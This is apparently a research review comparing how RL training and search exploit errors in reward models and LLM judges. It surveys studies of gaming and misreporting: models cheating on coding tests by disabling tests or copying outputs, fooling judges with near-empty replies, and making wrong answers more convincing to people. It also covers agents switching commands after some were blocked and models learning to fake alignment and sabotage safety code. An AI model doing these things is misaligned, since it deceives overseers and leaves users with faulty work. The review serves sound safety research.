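Training looked gentler than search in that comparison, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. Training was therefore not the more damaging method on this grader, though it did eventually lower the gold score. The curves are averages and don't show whether the two methods exploited the same errors.

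Two other results are mildly reassuring. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although one might expect a more capable policy to find more exploits. A KL penalty also had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, as the formulas for a tabular policy predict. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and warned that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its grader.

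The reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that curve fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank the starting policy's outputs by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given output. Best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples all have to score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/n, so

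KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of 5.9 with 1,000 samples and 10.0 with 60,000. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi trained policies that went past 200, which best-of-n could match only with about 10⁸⁷ samples. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling d, the square root of the KL divergence, therefore takes about twice as many steps in reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-n would need to go from 1,000 samples to about 50 billion.

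The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so an exploit that the starting policy produces once in 10¹² answers appears at most once in 10⁹ answers under best-of-1,000, however highly the grader scores it. Training without a penalty does not limit the increase in this way.

A given KL divergence also reflects different amounts of optimization under the two methods. A policy that switches from "do not" to "don't" increases its KL divergence from the starting policy without changing either score much, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a lot. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods.

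The exponential reweighting formula from the previous section makes Gao and colleagues' result more surprising. The formula gives the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence, and selecting among samples comes very close to it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) shows this for a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, the variant's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same average score. Exact natural gradient training of a tabular policy would follow the same formula, so its average score at a given KL divergence would be almost identical to that of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' training runs looked very different from best-of-n, which suggests that much of the change in their policies had little to do with the score.

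Khalaf and colleagues also studied whether quality has to fall as n grows. They conclude that average quality changes direction at most once, so it may rise and then fall, or keep rising. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which appears too broad. For example, if quality at rank u is 1 + 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, the average peaks at n = 2, bottoms out near n = 10 and then rises again. The conclusion does hold when quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

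### Grader errors with light and heavy tails

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain why the gold score fell. If true quality and the grader's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, half of every extra point of proxy score reflects true quality on average, however high the score goes. Gao and colleagues derived this rule and noted that the gold score would never decline under it, so their proxies must have had errors of another kind.

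*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result of optimizing a grader depends heavily on the size of its rarest errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The grader's score is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

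If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can score as highly as one likes while remaining arbitrarily close to the starting policy. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to compensate.
3. The average score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now score more than t.
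4. As t increases, the KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the grader's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by more than 10 if it increases the frequency of outputs with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.15. With errors above 1,000,000, a frequency of one in 100,000 is enough, and the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the error instead had a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

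The policy in this construction answers almost every prompt as it did before. If true value is light-tailed, its average therefore stays near the starting level, while the score rises without limit and the KL penalty barely increases.

The result reverses if V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then makes the best policy's average true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found much the same split between heavy and light tails, under slightly stronger conditions, when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. So the distribution of errors can matter more than the choice between training and search.

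El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a separate proof that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that with an ordinary KL penalty the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together. Training would also first have to sample the outputs that the constructed policy relies on, which the starting policy may produce once in a billion answers or less.

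Training can find an extreme error in the reward when that error lies close to the policy's normal behaviour. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" a little too often. By the end, they were mostly the word "the", and the score had passed a billion. Every ordinary English answer contains the word, so training could increase its use gradually.

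Best-of-n gave similar results on simulated data. With normal errors, true value rose steadily up to 65,536 samples. With lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, true value started to fall after 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases, and later in the sixth. With the heaviest-tailed error tested, it never rose much.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed in two of these three tests. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a policy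 that a developer would train.

Random samples provide little information about the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring text. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly changes tokens in a sequence to raise its score. Over 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, it reached a top score of about 2.24, but that sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. For the same divergence, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million samples and raise the average score far more. Direct search found high-scoring text that no sensible policy would write, but hardly any of it raised the average score enough to justify the KL divergence required.

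These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed, which should make overoptimization avoidable, yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and true value aren't independent. Suppose a grader is exact about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed at every level of quality, but the answers with the very highest scores will mostly be mediocre ones that the grader overrated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case where the true goal falls to zero as optimization increases, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if the errors aren't concentrated in bad answers. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledged that a stronger search might find higher scores than theirs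 did.

### How often true reward falls in small environments

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied environments small enough to solve almost exactly, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew random pairs of reward functions, used one of each pair as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. For each proxy, they computed policies at increasing levels of optimization pressure, from a random policy to the one that scored best on the proxy. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

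The percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn and is not a forecast for language models. These failures did not require rare, enormous grader errors, and the algorithm did not need luck to find errors because it had access to the whole environment.

The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These points fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases steadily. Suppose true reward increases to the north and proxy reward to the northeast. Optimization starts inside the shape and heads northeast, so both rewards rise. Eventually it reaches a side that runs east and slightly south. It can then gain more proxy reward only by moving along that side, which lowers true reward.

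If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of the path always raises true reward. Each new wall turns the path and creates a risk that true reward will decline, and this risk grows with the angle. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path. Karwowski and colleagues used this to design a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold set by that limit. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it guards against a decline for every possible true reward within the angle. It also gives no guarantee if the developer underestimates the angle.

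This supports the view that training has a safe early period, at least when the proxy and true rewards point in broadly similar directions. Knowing when that period ends requires an independent measure of the grader's accuracy.

### Training compared with deliberate attacks

More recent experiments have compared training with methods designed to find a grader's errors. Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker that fooled a reward model on every prompt, while ordinary training did so on about 8%. They also tried a search that swaps words for synonyms. It fooled the reward model on about 19% of test prompts, but never with an answer that the gold model ranked among the worst 5%.

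They repeated the comparison on three large reward models. The table gives the percentage of cases where the reward model preferred an answer that people judged to be worse. People judged 50 cases for each method. Ordinary training again continued well past its best point.

| Reward model | Synonym search | Ordinary training | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
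| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The methods mostly found different exploits. In the smaller experiment, ordinary training often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacker found a different flaw in each of the three large reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. In the smaller experiment, the attacker and the ordinary policies started from the same model and both used reinforcement learning, so the difference came from the attacker's reward, which steered it away from real improvements.

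Direct search is not always the stronger method, though. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores process reward models give to flawed solutions. These models score each step of a solution to a mathematical problem. On the smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, 100 added tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44.

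Reinforcement learning nevertheless exploited the Qwen model. The policy learned to write almost nothing, which left few steps to mark as wrong. Across the experiments, trained policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The search failed partly because Tiwari and colleagues let it add text but not delete any. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so adding tokens to a flawed solution can do little to raise its score. A policy that writes its own solution can leave the flawed step out.

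The exploits differed on the Skywork models too. Search found strings of connecting words like "therefore" and "thus", while training produced elaborate but faulty reasoning. Both exploit a grader that rewards the style of an argument rather than its substance, so they may share a cause. The problems were very hard for the policy, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it had little chance of scoring well by solving them.

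The starting policy can matter as much as the method. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and no KL penalty. A fixed code replaced each token of the model's answer with another before the reward model read it, so even a sensible answer reached the reward model as gibberish. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a widely used benchmark.

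Before training, the scrambled answers scored −18 on average, and about 1% of them beat reference answers by GPT-5. After training, they scored +43.8, compared with +17.5 for GPT-5, and all 800 test answers beat their references. Random tokens scored −3.4 and never beat the reference, so training had found particular patterns of nonsense that the grader scores highly.

This is strong evidence that ordinary policy-gradient updates can reach extreme exploits without any information about the grader beyond its scores. But Zhang and colleagues had to scramble the text to reach them. A policy that starts by writing normal English would almost never sample such strings.

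They also tried a second code with a different starting model. Training again ended in an exploit, this time different gibberish that scored +33.6, ten points below the first run's score on the same grader. Argmax search over all texts would have returned something that scored at least as high as the better of the two, so the second run stopped well short of the maximum.

### Newer comparisons of training with best-of-n

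*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training. This is because best-of-n uses only the ranking, while the size of each training update depends on the differences between scores. If a reward model ranks perfectly but scores good answers only slightly above bad ones, the policy will learn very slowly.

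*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar mismatch in practice. Reward models built for a different policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well with best-of-n but lagged in PPO. One plausible reason is that best-of-n picks from answers the starting policy already gives, while training moves the policy toward answers on which the reward model may be less reliable. Neither comparison shows whether the two methods found the same exploits, because poor training results can come from slow learning as well as reward hacking.

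Training can also raise the score much further than best-of-n can with a practical number of samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write programs that draw pictures, and compared its best of N attempts with the best of N from an early checkpoint. By extrapolation, the trained model would keep its advantage until each model had made between 1 million and 100 million attempts. Earlier work on mathematics had put the figure at 100 to 1,000. The comparison measures the training score and doesn't identify exploits, but when the grader is wrong, training can go just as far in exploiting its errors.

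Indirect evidence suggests that deliberate attacks and ordinary training share some exploits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with reward models hardened against attacks did better than policies trained with the original reward models, and tended to stay closer to their starting point. Hardening may have helped by removing exploits that training also finds, but it may also have improved the reward models more generally. Stronger hardening did not significantly improve the policies' answers further, which is consistent with ordinary training rarely reaching many of the exploits that attacks find.

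## Grader errors that language models learned to exploit in training

The most useful thing to know about any case of reward hacking is how often the policy produced the exploit before training. Everyone in the dispute expects training to make an exploit more common if it already appeared in one answer in ten. But if training found an exploit that had appeared in only one answer in a billion, that would be strong evidence against the view that training only reshapes what the policy already does. Researchers often report how common an exploit became but not how common it was at the start, so some of the best-known cases do little to settle the dispute.

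### Human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. The models had only seven billion parameters, so the study is now partly of historical interest.

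The graders used in training substituted for human judges. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used either a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments or a general one fitted to the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the grader ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checked a program with about two simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which they were seeing. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

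| Grader used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people approved before training | Wrong answers people approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the models had mostly learned to make wrong answers more convincing. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the graders' errors had caused both problems.

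People already approved between three and five in ten of the starting policy's wrong answers, and training multiplied that share by only about 1.5 or 1.6. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. Training did not require a new way to mislead people, because the starting policy already produced plenty of convincing and unconvincing answers to compare. This is similar to Christiano's argument about graders that slightly prefer a confident tone.

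Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a human judge wrote, although those tests played no part in training. Wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied more on tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. An exploit that a policy learns against one grader can therefore also work on another with similar weaknesses.

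### Language-model judges

Developers often replace human raters with a second language model, which decides whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct.

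Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty replies on a range of judges. The Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" for 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set. GPT-4o accepted one of the ten replies for 54% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. To fix this, they took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to the judges' training data. Judges trained on the expanded data accepted almost none of the ten replies.

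The exploit is probably closer to normal behaviour than it seems. Ordinary solutions often begin with phrases like these, so the policy only had to stop writing early. We can't tell from the collapse how often it did so before training.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) counted how often a policy gave worthless replies before and during training. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against seven different judges. They listed 14 kinds of worthless reply, including a lone bracket and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The starting policy gave such replies in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. When they trained it against a judge that was easy to fool, it gave only five in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit the judge.

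To get any reward hacking, the researchers first had to train the policy on examples of it. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each kind of worthless reply. In 12 of the 21 runs that started from these policies and used hard problems, the policy learned an exploit within 300 updates.

Lyu and colleagues could predict which exploit would take off first. They call the key quantity exposure:

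exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers per update (256 here), p is how often the starting policy gives the reply, and f is how often the judge accepts it. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits in each early update. Suppose, for example, that one reply makes up 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while another makes up 0.3% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Their exposures are about 3.1 and 0.7, so training should find the first one sooner, whereas argmax search would pick the second.

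In all 12 runs, the exploit with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. In six of those runs, the judge accepted a different exploit more often. This is some of the most direct evidence that training and argmax search can lead to different exploits of the same grader, at least at first.

The difference sometimes disappeared with more training. In four later runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits, and the one that was more common at the start spread first, although the judge accepted it less often. By update 300, the other exploit had overtaken it in three of the four runs. The reweighting formula for a tabular policy predicts this, since a higher score eventually outweighs a lower starting probability. It didn't happen in the fourth run because the policy had stopped sampling the other exploit, so training could not reinforce it.

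Exploits became common only on hard problems. GRPO reinforces each answer in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.7 at q = 0.64, so an exploit on a problem that the policy can't solve is reinforced more than twice as strongly as one on a problem that it usually solves.

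Patching a judge as exploits appear may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs that had ended in an exploit, adding a rule that rejected it. Another exploit spread instead, only 10 or 20 updates later than the first one had. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation either. The policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run, because the more accurate judge happened to accept more of the planted replies.

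I would not read too much into how quickly the second exploit appeared, since the researchers had planted 14 exploits. The runs without planted exploits better show what happens naturally, but they were short. The planted exploits earned between 234 and 804 rewards before their use rose sharply. The original policy could expect fewer than 0.03 rewards per update, even from a judge that accepted every worthless reply, so it would need thousands of updates to earn that many. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without planted exploits, so some combinations of policy and judge are evidently much less safe.

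Most exploits of judges are less extreme than an empty reply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied judges that mark answers against a fixed list of criteria. A policy can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. In the paper's experiments, the judge's score kept rising while the score from a much more expensive judge rose and then fell, on one benchmark by 22 points from its peak. Language models already write bulleted summaries often, so training wouldn't have to search for that exploit.

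### Coding tests when the model knows the exploits

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reports that Claude models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that had exploitable tests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers told the models about the exploits beforehand, so the models did not have to discover them unaided. In one version, the system prompt contained hints about the exploits. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking, written to look like ordinary training text. A model trained on such documents tends to behave as if it believes them. Too many of them could make a model misbehave even before reinforcement learning, which the researchers avoided by diluting them to 1% of the training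 mix.

This was a reasonable design for studying what happens after a model learns to cheat. It provides little evidence about whether training would have found the exploits without help, because the hints and documents were included to make the policy try them. The rate of cheating without them would distinguish between the views of training.

The study is famous for finding that models that had learned to cheat on tests also behaved badly in unrelated situations. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that later training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

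The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the broader misbehaviour. Why this works is poorly understood. One common explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules if it cheats against its instructions, but learns only to do what the prompt allows if it has permission.

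Both sides can cite this result, whatever explains it. The score pushed the models towards the exploit, and giving them permission to use it did not remove that pressure, as critics of Turner's exemption would expect. But the same exploits with the same rewards produced quite different models, which supports Turner's point that we have to look at what the network was computing when it received the reward.

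Jose and Stastny reproduced the main findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems to require wrong answers, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted at two exploits: ending the program before the tests ran and copying in the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly 100% of the time after 24 updates. Training that short can only amplify behaviour that the policy samples frequently from early on. In some runs the model never learned to cheat, and the misbehaviour did not increase in those runs.

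Here too, models that cheated with permission scored about the same on tests of broader misbehaviour as models that never cheated. But Jose and Stastny mention another replication, from 2026, in which permission made no measurable difference.

The researchers' own idea was to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and learned to cheat faster, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 updates. It also misbehaved more widely than models that cheated without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The faster learning matters most for the question of adversarial pressure, because the documents changed only the policy that training started from, not the grader or the training method.

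### Coding tests when nobody supplies a hint

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models discover such exploits without help. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file to fill in and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The training grader checks only whether the test passes, but the researchers can check separately whether the solution is right.

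Two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzle instead, even though the exploit was available throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not learned to cheat and briefly fine-tuned them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it was stuck. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests, as a developer who trusted the tests would, and 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated close to 0% of the time. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, several began cheating within about 100 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning, the same model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

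I find this the most informative of the coding studies because the grader, task and training method stayed the same, while a tiny change in the starting policy determined whether training led to honest work or almost total cheating. This is strong evidence against treating training as argmax search, which would give the same result for both starting policies. The finding isn't very reassuring, though, because the contamination came from an ordinary practice, and a developer who measured the cheating rate before reinforcement learning would have found it close to zero.

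Some models switched from solving puzzles honestly to cheating, even though a correct solution and a cheat earn the same full score. They probably switched because honest attempts often fail, while a cheat that disables the test nearly always works. The pictures of diamonds were likewise a more reliable way to earn reward than real diamonds.

The starting policy also affected how models cheated. One model that learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The model trained on o4-mini's cheats disabled the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after it was trained on the contaminated examples.

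The cheating carried over to tasks not used in training. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. The models copied visible test answers into their programs, a different exploit from the one they had used in training.

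How often a policy cheats at the start of training does not reliably predict how soon cheating will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known exploits and noted when cheating first reached half of all samples. Policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. For the same starting policy, the timing varied a lot with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem. Cheating reached half of samples sooner when there were more samples per problem or when training moved from easy problems to hard ones.

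This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within a single run, where every exploit faces the same settings. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs with different settings. The starting rate can therefore be a good predictor of which exploit comes first even if it poorly predicts when.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when cheating will take over in other runs, with a median error of about 11%. They used it to choose a better order for the same problems, and training then ran almost twice as long before cheating took over. This somewhat supports the view that developers can limit the pressure, though a delay only helps if they stop training before cheating takes over or use the extra time to fix the tests.

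One comparison between finished models is consistent with these experiments. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. If R1-Zero's rate before training was close to 0.6%, a batch of a few hundred samples would usually have contained an exploit or two. But this is one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways.

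### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case from a commercial product in 2026 involves a fairly harmless error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several versions of the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before, and the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

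The grader was a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to score the answers with them higher. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By my arithmetic, goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

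OpenAI reports only relative increases in the use of "goblin", not the starting rate. That rate cannot have been zero, because "goblin" is an ordinary word that a model asked to be playful will sometimes use. The policy therefore already wrote the kind of text that the grader mistakenly favored, and training made it more common, as all three views predict.

OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse, because developers reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning data, which made the next model more likely to produce the same words. This loop matters for any argument that relies on a low starting rate, because the rate is low only relative to a particular starting policy, and one model's rewarded habits can become part of the next model's starting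 point.

Correcting the grader took months. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had the habit. Users could see this error, but a developer would have had more trouble noticing a small preference, such as one for answers that overstate their evidence.

Rogero's overview includes more serious cases. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its coding agents were using to cheat, the agents tried other commands. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and found a new way to use it within days after the company patched the flaws. These cases are weaker evidence that models learned to cheat in training, because Rogero gives no rate for the same behaviour before training.

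### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting policy

In most of these cases, the policy could already produce the exploit before reinforcement learning began. Researchers have studied whether training can teach a policy behaviour it could not already produce, but mainly by looking at correct solutions to hard problems. Their results apply to exploits to some extent, since the update rule reinforces a high-scoring output in the same way whether it is a correct solution or an exploit.

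The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model averages 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the second.

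Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied several families of models and several training algorithms, and concluded that the reasoning in the trained models' solutions was already present in the base models. Training made good solutions more frequent, but sometimes the trained model no longer found solutions that the base model could reach with enough attempts. If the same holds for exploits, a developer could in principle look for future reward hacking by sampling the policy many times before training it.

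*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the curves cross in the same way for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and calls the answer decisive. That claim is too strong for a test on 30 problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model gained 2.1 percentage points, equivalent to less than one problem.

Some later work found the opposite. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial task in which the researchers could inspect every step of a solution. On the hardest problems, the base model almost never succeeded even with 1,024 attempts, whereas the trained model solved them reliably within 16. This is especially relevant to exploits because the ordinary method was too long for the space available, so the model needed shortcuts. The grader checked only the outcome, so an invalid shortcut could earn the reward just as a valid one could.

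In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified objective solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a model trained with GRPO solved. The base model also assigned very low probability to the text of those solutions, so it probably would not have written them with a few more attempts. Three problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found may be due partly to the training method.

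*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim on weaker grounds. After three rounds of training, its model did better in two attempts than the base model did in 16. But training could produce the same result by making existing solutions ten times as likely. If the base model solves a problem 3% of the time, it will fail all 16 attempts more often than not, even though the solution would not be new to it.

Pass@k tests can miss rare behaviours that training finds. A one-in-a-million behaviour will almost never appear in 1,024 attempts, but a long training run can easily sample it. A trained model can therefore do something the base model never did in testing, even though training only reinforced behaviour that the policy sampled. So the pass@k studies can't show that an exploit is out of reach, and the contrary results don't show that training reinforces behaviour the policy never sampled.

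Other recent studies examine how a policy gets its first successes. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training stalls on problems beyond the model's reach because no sample is correct, so there is nothing to reinforce. Its remedy is a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. A sequence of tasks with slightly flawed tests could unintentionally give a policy its first successful exploits in the same way.

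*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a small artificial world, where the model had to learn to switch to a new action after its own attempts failed. Whether training went beyond the base model depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the new action. Successes on different rules added up because they all strengthened the same mechanism in the network. The experiments didn't include a large language model. If the result holds there, an exploit that is rare on every task could still be rewarded often enough across thousands of tasks to become a general habit.

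A policy can also combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model individual functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning helped the model learn the combination, which it then used in new settings. But another 2025 study in the same review found that training mostly made models more dependable on problems they already knew how to approach, and that weak planning held them back on unfamiliar ones.

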